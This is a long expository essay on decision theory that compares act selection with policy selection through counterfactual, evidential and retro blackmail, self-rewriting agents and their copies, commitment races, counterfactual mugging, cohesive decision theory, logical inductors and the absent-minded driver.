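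Soares and Fallenstein describe a case, which they call counterfactual blackmail, in which refusing is the better policy even if nobody else ever makes a threat. An artificial agent has grown rich by trading on the stock market. A researcher with a reputation for honesty gets hold of its source code, which allows him to predict perfectly how it would respond to him. He has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost him and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the agent can stop it only by sending him $100 million. The researcher is very risk-averse, so he releases the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay.

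Suppose the agent receives a message proving that the virus has been released. Paying loses $100 million and refusing loses $150 million, so paying is the best act. CDT and EDT agents both pay, because nothing they do now can recall the virus.

The ranking reverses for policies, and refusing is better than paying. If the agent's policy is to pay, the researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects $100 million. If its policy is to refuse, he foresees that he would lose $150 million, so he leaves the virus alone and the agent loses nothing. In the umbrella case, it made no difference what a policy prescribed after an observation with zero probability, but here it matters because the threat has zero probability only if the policy is to refuse.

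The conflict arises when the threat comes only once, so it doesn't depend on reputation. If paying raised the chance of another $100 million demand by more than 50 percentage points, the expected cost of that demand would exceed the $50 million saved by paying, and even an agent that evaluated single acts would refuse.

### When the blackmailer makes mistakes

Let p be the chance that the researcher threatens an agent whose policy is to pay, and r the chance that he threatens one whose policy is to refuse. In millions of dollars, the paying policy has an expected loss of 100p and the refusing policy an expected loss of 150r. Refusing is therefore better when

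150r < 100p

that is, when r is less than two-thirds of p. The difference between the two losses can also be written as

100p − 150r = 100(p − r) − 50r

The first term on the right is what refusing saves by deterring threats. The second is its extra cost when a threat comes anyway.

| Chance that he threatens a payer | Chance that he threatens a refuser | Loss from paying policy | Loss from refusing policy |
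|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $100 million | $0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | $90 million | $15 million |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | $60 million | $60 million |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $50 million | $75 million |

In the last row, the researcher's forecasts are no better than guesses, so a policy of refusing does not deter the threat. The best policy is then to pay, as it would be if the virus were a natural disaster that the agent could avert for $100 million.

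The researcher has his own reason to avoid threatening an agent that will refuse. He gains $100 million if the agent pays and loses $150 million if it refuses, so he would need to be more than 60% confident of payment even if he were indifferent to risk. The agent therefore doesn't always have to refuse. If he can predict how often it pays but not whether it will pay in a particular case, an agent that pays slightly less than 60% of the time is still a bad target. If he threatens it by mistake, its expected loss is about $120 million, instead of the $150 million it would lose if it always refused.

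The ratio of the demand to the damage determines how accurate the blackmailer's predictions must be for refusing to be the better policy. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), a blackmailer demands $1,000 to stop a program that will otherwise publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000. If the blackmailer always threatens payers, refusing is better only when she threatens refusers less than 0.1% of the time. At an error rate of 0.09%, refusing has an expected loss of $900, compared with $1,000 for paying. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the agent should pay if the error rate is "0.011%", but this seems to be a misprint for 0.11%, since the expected loss from refusing is only $110 at 0.011% and $1,100 at 0.11%.

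Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent asks what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output. At an error rate of 0.09%, an FDT agent refuses even after receiving the letter, when it knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost it $1,000,000.

### A message that is only evidence

In counterfactual blackmail, the agent's policy affects whether it faces any danger. Soares and Fallenstein contrast this with evidential blackmail, in which the policy affects only whether the agent hears about the danger.

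There is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company in which the agent has invested, and a scandal would cost the agent $150 million. The honest researcher finds out whether there is one. He also predicts whether the agent would send him $100 million in response to a certain message. He sends the message if there is no scandal and he expects the agent to pay, or if there is a scandal and he expects it to refuse. In the message, he explains all this without revealing which condition holds, and asks for the money.

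An agent that follows EDT reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, but if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million, so it pays. An agent that follows CDT refuses, because the scandal either has already happened or hasn't, and paying can't change that.

| Policy | If there is a scandal (0.4%) | If there is no scandal (99.6%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
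| Pay on receiving the message | No message; loses $150 million | Message; pays $100 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse on receiving the message | Message; loses $150 million | No message; loses nothing | $0.6 million |

Both policies include the same $0.6 million for the scandal (0.004 × $150 million). The paying policy adds $99.6 million (0.996 × $100 million), and the agent gets nothing in return.

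Defenders of EDT often reply to such examples that an agent who knows its own inclinations will stop treating its act as evidence. In Susan's case, once she has noticed how much she wants to smoke, she learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this defence fails here. In their version, the bad news is a termite infestation. An agent who follows EDT pays even if it is nearly certain in advance that it will, because the message links payment to the absence of termites however well the agent knows itself.

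EDT does better when the agent applies it to policies before any message arrives. The agent's policy is then no evidence about the scandal, so a policy of paying is worth −$100.2 million and a policy of refusing is worth −$0.6 million, and the agent chooses to refuse. Evaluating policies also corrects both EDT and CDT in counterfactual blackmail.

### The argument for choosing policies

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a decision theory should use policy selection. The agent considers every policy, finds the one with the highest ex ante value, and does what that policy prescribes for the observation it has made. The trading program would reason that the best policy is to refuse if the virus is out, that the virus is out, and that it should therefore refuse. In a sense, they say, it acts as though it can't tell whether it is seeing a real virus or is only part of the researcher's forecast.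 Wei Dai's 2009 updateless decision theory includes the same idea.

Their main argument is that an agent that selects policies can still do whatever is best after each observation when that is the best policy, but an agent that always conditions on what it has observed can't always follow the best policy. So whenever the two methods differ, they say, the agent that selects policies does better.

We can put this as a short proof. Let π* be the policy that prescribes the act with the highest in-the-moment value after each observation. It is one of the policies on the list, and the best policy on a list is at least as good as any other policy on it:

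max V(π) ≥ V(π*)

In counterfactual blackmail, the left side is 0 and the right side is −$100 million.

The proof is sound, but it holds by construction because V is the ex ante value. There is an equally short proof for the other side, since after any observation, the act with the highest in-the-moment value is at least as good as the act that any policy prescribes there. Once the virus is out, the agent that pays is $50 million better off than the one that refuses. Each method does best by the standard it was designed to meet, so the imitation argument can't settle the dispute over when to compute the score.

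A designer has a good reason to decide before the threat. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a designer who uses CDT to choose which agent to expose to a blackmailing researcher will build one that refuses, because the choice of program comes before the researcher's forecast and affects it. In Sjölander's terms, the decision theory then affects the agent's utility directly, since a program that refuses may benefit from its policy without ever having to refuse.

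It is harder to see why an agent already facing a threat should use the early score. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz agrees with causal theorists that committing to one-boxing before the prediction can be rational even though choosing it afterwards is not. He adds that a person who has committed in this way makes no further decision when the boxes arrive and merely carries out the plan.

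He doubts that we should bind ourselves to one-box in every Newcomb problem we might meet. We might also meet "Newcomb's Revenge", in which a demon leaves the opaque box empty for people it expects to one-box in the original problem and fills it for people it expects to two-box there. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge. If the demon is right 99% of the time, committed one-boxers average $11,000 there and committed two-boxers average $991,000. Being a one-boxer gains an average of $979,000 in the original problem and costs an average of $980,000 in the Revenge, so it is profitable overall only if we are at least slightly more likely to meet the original problem than the Revenge.

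Policy selection can handle this if the policy covers both problems and the agent assigns a probability to meeting each. Schwarz's example rules out the claim that one disposition is best whatever the world is like. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT seems to do best in fair problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. The Revenge isn't fair by this definition, though Schwarz sees no reason to think it less fair than the original.

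Whether such a problem matters depends on what we want a decision theory for. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a policy-based version of CDT, but separates the search for an ideal theory from the question of what to program into an artificial agent. Someone choosing a program may reasonably ignore a problem the agent would never meet, but someone looking for the ideal theory can't. A designer who expects blackmailers but no vengeful demons therefore has a stronger case for policy selection than the philosopher does.

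### An agent and its copy

A designer might hope to avoid the whole issue by building an intelligent agent that can rewrite itself and leaving it to find a better decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein argue that this would not work. Their argument begins with an agent that follows CDT and is going to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy. Each player cares only about its own payoff:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
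|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

At time 1, the agent can rewrite itself. At time 2, someone copies it. At time 3, each of the two agents can rewrite itself, and at time 4 they play.

At time 1, whatever the agent writes into its program will also be in the copy. If it leaves itself unchanged, both agents defect and it gets 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate, both cooperate and it gets 2. Under CDT, the agent should therefore rewrite itself, after which it no longer follows CDT.

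Suppose the agent misses this chance. At time 3 the copy is a separate machine that the agent can't influence. If q is the probability that the copy will cooperate, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 2q + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever q is, so the agent doesn't rewrite itself. The copy reasons the same way, and each gets 1.

The agent has the same preferences at both times, but its method of working out what would happen if it rewrote itself has changed. Soares and Fallenstein call an agent's preferences and this method together its optimisation target. The target can therefore drift even though the preferences stay the same. At time 1, a CDT agent would pay to prevent this drift by precommitting.

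The reasoning at time 3 would be correct for an engineer who could reprogram just one of the two agents after the copying. The engineer would do best to make that agent defect, for a payoff of 3 against a copy that cooperates. Soares and Fallenstein accept this, but they object that the agent at time 3 is in a different position, because its copy runs the same program and will reach the same conclusion.

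The match needn't be perfect. If the other player does the same as the agent with probability m, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2m and defecting has one of m + 3(1 − m). By this calculation, cooperating is better when m is greater than 0.75. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an agent could be in this position with its own programmers, if they know its workings well enough to predict it 90% of the time. Cooperating would then be worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2.

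### Retro blackmail

According to Soares and Fallenstein, a CDT agent that rewrites itself at time 1 would adopt the rule of choosing whatever would have been best, judged by causal effects from time 1 onwards. The agent then does well if it is copied or forecast after time 1, but still does badly if that happened before.

Retro blackmail exploits this. The virus and the sums are the same as before, but the researcher works from a copy of the agent's original source code. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself so that it will always refuse, after he takes the copy but before he decides whether to release the virus. He knows this and allows for it in his forecast.

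The agent would clearly benefit from rewriting itself, because the researcher would see from the original code that it was going to do so and would not release the virus. But an agent who follows CDT treats the forecast as something it can't influence. If t is the probability of a threat, its expected loss is $150t million if it rewrites itself and $100t million if it doesn't, so it stays as it is. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects $100 million.

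An earlier chance to rewrite itself wouldn't help the agent, because the original code is by definition the code before any rewriting. Nothing the agent ever does causally affects what the researcher reads. If the agent is sure the threat is coming, it would even pay $49 million to stop someone from installing the repair, since losing $149 million is better than losing $150 million.

Policy selection alone doesn't solve this, because an agent that scores policies by their causal effects from its creation onwards still pays. Soares and Fallenstein think the agent must also treat its choice as the choice of every instance of its program, including the one the researcher is examining. They try to formalize this idea with a procedure that searches for mathematical proofs about what each policy would lead to.

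An EDT agent that had not yet seen a threat would accept the repair, since rewriting itself would be evidence that the instance in the forecast does the same. But its target also changes, because it would bind itself to refuse before the message about the scandal and would rather pay after it.

More intelligence would not fix this, because the agent isn't making a mistake by its own standard. Its way of working out consequences makes the repair look like a loss of up to $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that self-improving agents would get better at hitting their targets but would not, by default, replace bad ones, so giving an agent the right preferences is not enough.

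The argument applies to repairs made after the original code exists. Whoever writes that code acts before it can be copied, and so influences the researcher's forecast. A designer who follows CDT therefore has a causal reason to write a program that refuses blackmail, but a program that followed CDT would have no causal reason to change itself into one that refuses.

The proposed remedy has its own problems. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, imagines a man deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have existed, and he values existing very highly. So FDT tells him to have children and be miserable, even though he already exists. The reasoning is much like that of the program that refuses to pay because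 the researcher would have foreseen its refusal. Anyone who accepts the program's refusal but rejects the advice to have children needs an account of which past choices an agent should treat as its own.

### Threats that come anyway

Schwarz also objects to refusing in the ordinary case. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer one dollar. You are certain that nothing like this will happen again, and the blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting people but not infallible. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. He thinks it is irrelevant that people who refuse seldom receive such threats, since you have already received one and cannot choose not to have received it.

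He admits that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its view from premises the other accepts. But refusing looks insane largely because the demand is so small, and the size of the demand also affects the policy's score. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and the blackmailer always threatens payers, refusing is the better policy only if she threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. If she threatens more than that, policy selection agrees with Schwarz that you should pay. When the demand is two-thirds of the damage, as in counterfactual blackmail, much less accurate predictions can justify refusing, and refusing after a threat loses you only 50% more than paying.

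Schwarz also points out that FDT favours refusing mainly because of situations in which no threat arrives and the agent has nobody to refuse. He therefore thinks that defenders of FDT should stop presenting its scores as claims about what would happen if the agent performed the act, which is what we would normally judge an act by.

Schwarz also suggests that designers could keep CDT and change the agent's preferences instead. If defying the researcher is worth more than $50 million to the agent, it will refuse to pay once the virus is out, even though it evaluates only the act. The researcher foresees this and doesn't threaten it. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have solved similar problems by giving people pride and concern for others. Concern for others works in the Prisoner's Dilemma too. If each agent values the other's payoff as much as its own, cooperating is worth 4 rather than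 3 if the copy cooperates, and 3 rather than 2 if the copy defects.

An optimisation target consists of preferences and a way of working out consequences. Schwarz changes the preferences, while Soares and Fallenstein change how consequences are worked out. His solution is easier to specify because it needs no theory of what would follow if a program had a different output. But an agent that prefers to defy blackmailers would refuse even one whose forecasts are worthless. Refusing would then deter nobody, and the agent would lose $150 million instead of $100 million. It would also still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This doesn't worry Schwarz, because he thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours.

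### Blackmailers who commit first

So far the researcher has responded to the agent's policy, but he could have a policy of his own. Suppose he commits himself to releasing the virus whatever he expects the agent to do. In millions of dollars, with his result first and the agent's second, the outcomes are:

| Researcher's policy | Agent's policy is to pay | Agent's policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
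| Threaten only if he expects payment | +100, −100 | 0, 0 |
| Threaten whatever he expects | +100, −100 | −150, −150 |

If the agent chooses its policy after learning of the blackmailer's commitment, its best policy is to pay. If the blackmailer learns that the agent will refuse no matter what he commits to, his best policy is to leave it alone. Each therefore wants to set a policy that the other must take as given.

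Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this can lead to disaster. Agents who care only about the expected consequences of their acts will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will themselves give in to credible threats. Each therefore has a reason to commit before the others do. Which agent counts as first depends less on time than on what each knows about the other's commitments when it makes its own. Adopting an updateless procedure is like making many commitments at once, so agents are under pressure to adopt one early, before they have thought through what they are committing to.

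*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* gives a partial answer by comparing a committed blackmailer to a boulder in the road. Drivers should swerve around a boulder that rolled there naturally, but not around someone who turned himself into a boulder because he expected them to swerve. Similarly, tenants should pay their rent, because a landlord would evict them to let the flat to someone else even if threats never worked.

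The same comparison of p and r applies to the blackmailer's decision to commit. If he would have committed even against agents who refuse, p and r are equal and the agent should pay. If he committed only because he expected payment, refusing would have deterred him. The agent therefore has to know why the blackmailer is unyielding, and a clever blackmailer will try to hide this, perhaps by sending a messenger who has no power to negotiate.

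The answer also doesn't help when both sides have committed themselves before learning about each other. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial agents that each think briefly about game theory and decide to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. They differ slightly on how much of a shared gain someone can demand before it counts as bullying. Years later they meet, each makes a demand that it considers fair and the other considers bullying, and their commitments force them into a war.

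## The counterfactual mugging: paying after the coin has landed

An agent that refuses to give in to blackmail does better because this policy prevents most threats. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which the agent's policy has no effect on what it sees, and the best policy still requires an act that only loses money. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it expects that the agent would have paid on tails. The predictor is honest and reliable, and the agent knows this. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails, and it will never meet the predictor again.

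| Policy | Heads (50%) | Tails (50%) | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | gains $10,000 | loses $100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

After tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth nothing, so agents who follow CDT refuse. Agents who follow EDT also refuse, because they already know how the coin landed and paying gives them no evidence that it landed heads.

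Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If it forecasts both payers and refusers correctly with probability r, paying is worth 5,000r − 50 dollars and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − r), since the predictor sometimes rewards a refuser by mistake. Paying is better when r is above 0.505. At 99% accuracy, paying is worth $4,900 and refusing is worth $50.

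In the transparent-box and blackmail cases, the best act differed from the best policy because the policy changed the probability of an observation. Here the coin lands heads half the time whatever the agent's policy is. This case instead violates the assumption that the payoff after an observation depends only on the act chosen there. If the coin lands heads, the agent does nothing, yet it receives $10,000 or nothing depending on what its policy prescribes for tails. Switching the policy from paying to refusing on tails raises the tails term of the ex ante value by $50 and lowers the heads term by $5,000.

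### Reasons to pay and reasons to refuse

An agent who knew about the game before the toss could commit to paying. Nesov suggests a contract under which it forfeits $1,000 to a third party if it refuses, which makes paying cheaper than refusing. The agent in his case has no time to sign anything, but it can see that it would have signed. One commenter on his post argues that this is reason enough to pay. If the coin had landed heads and the predictor had told you that you would have received $10,000 if you were someone who would pay on tails, you would wish you were. The commenter concludes that anyone who wants to be that kind of person should pay when tails comes up.

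Another commenter compares the agent to someone who comes home to find that a neighbour has bought a $100 lottery ticket on their behalf. It was one of the last two tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize, and it lost. Many people would feel they owed the neighbour the money. Others replied that repaying a neighbour preserves a friendship and encourages him to do the same again, and that neither reason applies to a predictor the agent will never meet again.

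The case for refusing to pay is that the $4,950 is an average over two outcomes, and the agent now knows that the good one did not happen. Generous odds on a horse are no reason to bet on it after it has lost. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality, so an agent that pays might be helping a copy of itself in a branch where the coin landed heads. Nesov excludes this reason for paying by stipulating that the coin lands tails in the overwhelming majority of branches.

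A symmetrical version of the game makes a stronger case against refusing. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, then gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent who always pays gains $9,900 every time. An agent who chooses each act causally refuses every time and gains nothing, so bad luck can't explain the result. This doesn't settle the original case, because the payer in the symmetrical game receives real money, while Nesov's agent pays for a benefit it knows it won't get.

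Barnett thinks an agent must ignore some of its observations in this way to take predictors seriously, and he counts this as a virtue when the agent needs to give reliable assurances. But that is a reason to want, before the toss, to be someone who pays, and the refuser never denied that such reasons exist.

### Blaming the agent or its lack of ropes

If an agent does badly only because it couldn't commit itself in time, perhaps its decision theory isn't at fault. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, defend this view with a puzzle. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that the offers end within a finite time. She may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden.

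Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns values to the outcomes in the story. The pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion is worth −10. Suppose Eve is sure that taking a piece now won't influence what she takes later. Whether she is expelled then depends only on whether she takes infinitely many other pieces, so taking this one makes no difference to that. Taking each piece is therefore better than refusing it, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing them all.

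If Eve can bind herself, meaning irrevocably commit herself to future acts, she can take the first million pieces and stop, for a total of almost 1. The commitment has to be very firm, because with even an independent one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each later offer, she would almost certainly give in infinitely often.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that an Eve who can't bind herself is rationally required to take every piece. They compare her to an infinite row of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on her behalf. Adviser 37 can't influence the others and so should recommend taking piece 37, and the same reasoning applies to every other adviser, so none of them makes a mistake. They blame Eve's suffering on her inability to bind herself, not on irrationality. They reject any further standard for judging the whole series of choices, because people face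 decisions one at a time and such a standard could not influence them when they choose.

Nesov's agent could likewise say that it would have committed before the toss to paying, but had no opportunity, and that it is now right to keep its $100.

Meacham objects to this excuse. A problem in which the agent can bind itself is a different problem, with more options, so a rule's success there doesn't justify its bad results here. Similarly, we don't excuse a decision rule's bad results on the ground that an omniscient agent would have avoided them. He accepts the excuse if no rule could do better without binding, but some rules can.

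He also shows that the excuse helps EDT more than CDT, which is awkward for Arntzenius and his colleagues because they are causal theorists. In a game Arntzenius later devised, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. An agent who follows EDT then always bets on the Red Sox, because that bet pays more if the agent is going to win and loses less if it is going to lose. It should expect to lose $7 over the series, while an agent who follows CDT bets on the Yankees and should expect to gain $7.

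An EDT agent that can bind itself beforehand commits to betting on the Yankees and does just as well. So anyone who accepts the excuse can't use this game as an objection to EDT. But if Newcomb's predictor makes its forecast before the agent is born, no commitment the agent makes can influence the forecast, and CDT agents stay poor whether or not they can bind themselves.

### Cohesive decision theory

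One of the rules that do better without binding is Meacham's own cohesive decision theory, under which agents do what they would have bound themselves to do. A comprehensive strategy *s* assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might ever face. Its score is

CoEU(s) = Σ_w ic(w : s) · iu(w)

where *w* ranges over the ways the world might turn out, *ic* stands for the agent's initial probabilities and *iu* for its initial utilities. The expression ic(w : s) is the initial probability of *w* on the supposition that the agent follows *s*, and a theorist can read the supposition causally or evidentially. As in policy selection, the agent performs the act that the highest-scoring strategy assigns to its current problem. If the agent's initial beliefs treat the coin as fair and the predictor as reliable, this means paying the $100. What the agent has learned since is part of the current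 problem, so it can affect which act the strategy prescribes, but not the strategy's score.

Meacham reports that several people have asked why anyone should do what seems reasonable by their initial probabilities when they now have better ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility with current probabilities, the objection assumes that cohesive decision theory is false. If it means whatever the correct rule prescribes, an agent who follows that rule is being reasonable now. He says we should accept a version of the theory to the extent that its prescriptions are intuitively correct. That defence works well for Eve, since nobody thinks she should get herself expelled, but it is weaker for the mugging, where many people intuitively favour keeping the money.

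Meacham admits that the theory also gives some unwelcome advice. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Going and staying sober scores higher than staying at home, because each strategy is scored as if she will follow it. On this theory she should therefore go, even though she believes she will probably drink. This is a serious fault when the theory is applied to a person, but it matters less for a program that reliably carries out its policy.

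### Updating on the next act or on the whole policy

An agent who reads the supposition evidentially faces a further choice when it acts more than once. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) study an agent that alternates between acts and observations in an environment whose hidden state contains information about the agent, such as what a predictor has found out. They show that EDT extends to this setting in two ways. An action-evidential agent predicts its next observation by updating on its next act alone, while a policy-evidential agent updates on its whole policy, including acts it has yet to perform. CDT has only one natural extension because causes run forward in time in their model, so intervening on a later act doesn't change the probabilities of earlier observations.

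To see the difference, suppose an agent can pay $1,000 before the toss to enter Nesov's game, with a predictor that never errs. The agent believes that 10% of those who enter would pay on tails.

- The action-evidential agent updates only on entering, so it gives a 10% chance to the predictor's expecting it to pay. It counts on 0.5 × 0.1 × 10,000 = $500 from heads whatever it plans to do on tails. Entering and then refusing is worth −$500, and entering and then paying is worth −$550, so it stays out.
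- The policy-evidential agent updates on the plan to pay as well. Entering and then paying is worth 5,000 − 50 − 1,000 = $3,950, so it enters.

Yet if the policy-evidential agent sees tails and then re-evaluates the rest of its policy, it will keep its $100. Everitt and colleagues call an agent time inconsistent when it abandons a plan after exactly the observation it had planned for. They attribute this to bad planning, because the agent wrongly predicted its own actions. An agent that foresaw its refusal to pay would have had no reason to enter. To follow through on its plan, the agent must also keep using the probabilities it had before the toss.

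### Whose probabilities?

If h is the probability of heads under the beliefs used to score the policy, a policy of paying a reliable predictor is worth 10,000h − 100(1 − h) dollars, which is positive when h is above 1/101. Whether paying is the better policy can therefore depend on whose beliefs are used. Suppose the agent initially believes the coin is fair, but its designer has examined the coin and knows that it has a 1 in 200 chance of landing heads. Paying is worth $4,950 by the agent's initial beliefs but −$49.50 by the designer's, so a designer who wants the agent to make money would build one that refuses. A designer who writes the program after seeing tails would also build an agent that refuses, even if the coin is fair.

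Meacham is uncomfortable using the agent's actual first beliefs, since it seems arbitrary to privilege them over, say, the last ones. He prefers the probabilities the agent ought to have with no evidence, or those an ideal subject in its situation would start with. These are less arbitrary but harder to identify, which was Greene's complaint about applying the theory to Newcomb's problem.

A commenter on Nesov's post imagines a rival who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Nesov's predictor. If p is the probability of meeting the rival instead of the predictor, the expected value is $4,950(1 − p) for a policy of paying and $10,000p for a policy of refusing, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. The rival resembles Schwarz's demon who punishes one-boxers, but it poses a stronger objection to an agent who ignores what it has learned. The agent could rule out the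 rival because it has met the predictor, but that meeting is an observation, just as the coin's result is. Anyone who wants the agent to take account of the meeting and ignore the coin needs a reason to treat the two differently.

A designer could have a reason to score policies by the beliefs held on a particular date. Someone who builds an agent today wants it to do well by the beliefs they hold today, so the agent should use everything the designer knows and plan for later observations. No date has this special importance for an agent nobody designed. A person could decide this morning to score policies by this morning's beliefs, and would then pay if the coin was tossed this afternoon but not if they saw it land yesterday.

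### A digit of pi instead of a coin

Suppose the predictor replaces the coin with a digit of pi, counting even as heads and odd as tails, and picks a digit so far along that the agent doesn't know it. Before calculating the digit, the agent gives each result a probability of one half, so a policy of paying on "odd" is worth $4,950, as before. But if the digit is odd, "the digit is even" is a mathematical falsehood, and a reasoner with unlimited computing power would have known this from the start.

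Going back to the beliefs held before any observation is therefore not enough. The agent has to go back to an earlier stage of its own thinking. Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes a way to do this with a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent works as follows:

1. It runs the inductor for a short time, to stage f(n), which is much earlier than the final stage n.
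2. It uses these rough probabilities to choose a policy for turning the later, better probabilities into an act.
3. It runs the inductor on to stage n.
4. It applies the policy to the result.

If working out the digit takes more computation than the inductor has done by stage f(n), the agent chooses its policy while both results still look possible. Paying has the higher expected value at that point, so in the long run the agent learns to choose a policy of paying. It then pays at stage n, even though it may know by then that the digit is odd.

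The difficulty is choosing f. One of Demski's examples is log n, which in base 2 means that an agent that runs to stage 1,000,000 would settle its policy at about stage 20. Choosing earlier covers digits that are easier to compute, but the agent then relies on cruder beliefs and has to take some crazy possibilities seriously. In another of his cases, a creator runs an agent only after checking that it will plant flowers, which the agent would rather not do but prefers to never existing. Demski's method makes the agent plant them only if it chooses its policy before it has worked out that it exists. He calls the method "a dirty trick" because it gives no guidance about how early to choose.

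The agent also can't reconsider its policy after thinking for longer, unless the policy allows for that. And in one problem, changing f doesn't help. An agent can stay off a bridge, which is worth 5, or cross it safely, which is worth 10. Like many learning programs, it sometimes acts at random to find out what happens. If it crosses as one of these experiments, a troll blows up the bridge and crossing is worth 0. Suppose the agent could prove at the early stage that crossing is worth 0. It would then never choose to cross, so any crossing would be an experiment, the troll would blow up the bridge, and crossing would be worth 0. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if there is a proof that crossing is worth 0, then crossing is worth 0. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove this about a claim can also prove the claim itself. The agent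 therefore avoids a bridge that it could have crossed safely.

Choosing the policy earlier only delays the problem, because f(n) grows with n and eventually reaches the proof. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and the researcher Paul Christiano commented that he didn't believe it without a more careful treatment of how the theorem applies.

### Doubts among the people who worked on it

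Years later, in a comment on Demski's post, Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could let a still earlier stage, f(f(n)), decide how to use stage f(n). Demski answered that it would be better to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore when it chooses its policy. If the agent ignores too many, he said, it could hand control to beings that we don't think exist, because its early beliefs gave them some probability. It could also miss chances to cooperate with distant agents who reason as it does if it ignores too few.

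Martín Soto, who had tried designs with several stages, was more pessimistic. He replied that extra stages give the agent more protection from facts it would be better off ignoring, but also make it base more of its decisions on its crudest beliefs. He thinks no general method can escape this trade-off, because whether a choice comes too early or too late depends on whether the agent has learned too little or too much. A designer could avoid both errors only by already knowing which information the agent should use. To know that, Soto says, the designer must either have thought about it at length, and so have taken in the facts in question, or have been lucky with their starting beliefs.

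## The absent-minded driver: planning without memory

The best act and the best policy can conflict even for an agent that nobody predicts, if it can't tell which of its decisions it is making. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. The second exit on the highway takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0. If he drives past both, he can't turn back and has to spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

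The walker with the umbrella met each decision point once and recognised it. The driver doesn't, so any plan he makes must treat the two exits alike. If he plans to exit he gets 0, and if he plans to continue he gets 1. He can do better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan's ex ante value is

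V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when 4 − 6p = 0, so the best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is worth 1.25.

Randomising helps because the driver must act differently at the two intersections to get home, but he can give himself only one instruction for both. Piccione and Rubinstein, following work by John Isbell in 1957, prove that randomising can't help an agent who never faces the same decision twice without knowing it.

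### Second thoughts at the exit

Suppose the driver adopts the best plan and comes to an exit. If he made this trip on many nights, he would reach the first exit every time and the second two-thirds of the time. Three-fifths of his arrivals would be at the first exit, so he has a credence (a degree of belief) of 3/5 that he is there now.

He then reconsiders. Let q be the probability with which he will continue from now on. At the first exit the new plan is worth 4q − 3q², and at the second it is worth q + 4(1 − q), or 4 − 3q. Its expected value is

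0.6(4q − 3q²) + 0.4(4 − 3q) = 1.6 + 1.2q − 1.8q²

Keeping q at 2/3 gives 1.6, but the best choice is q = 1/3, which gives 1.8. So the driver wants to change his plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox because two reasonable principles conflict. One is that nobody needs to revise an optimal plan unless their information or preferences change. The other is that people should maximise expected utility at every moment, given their beliefs.

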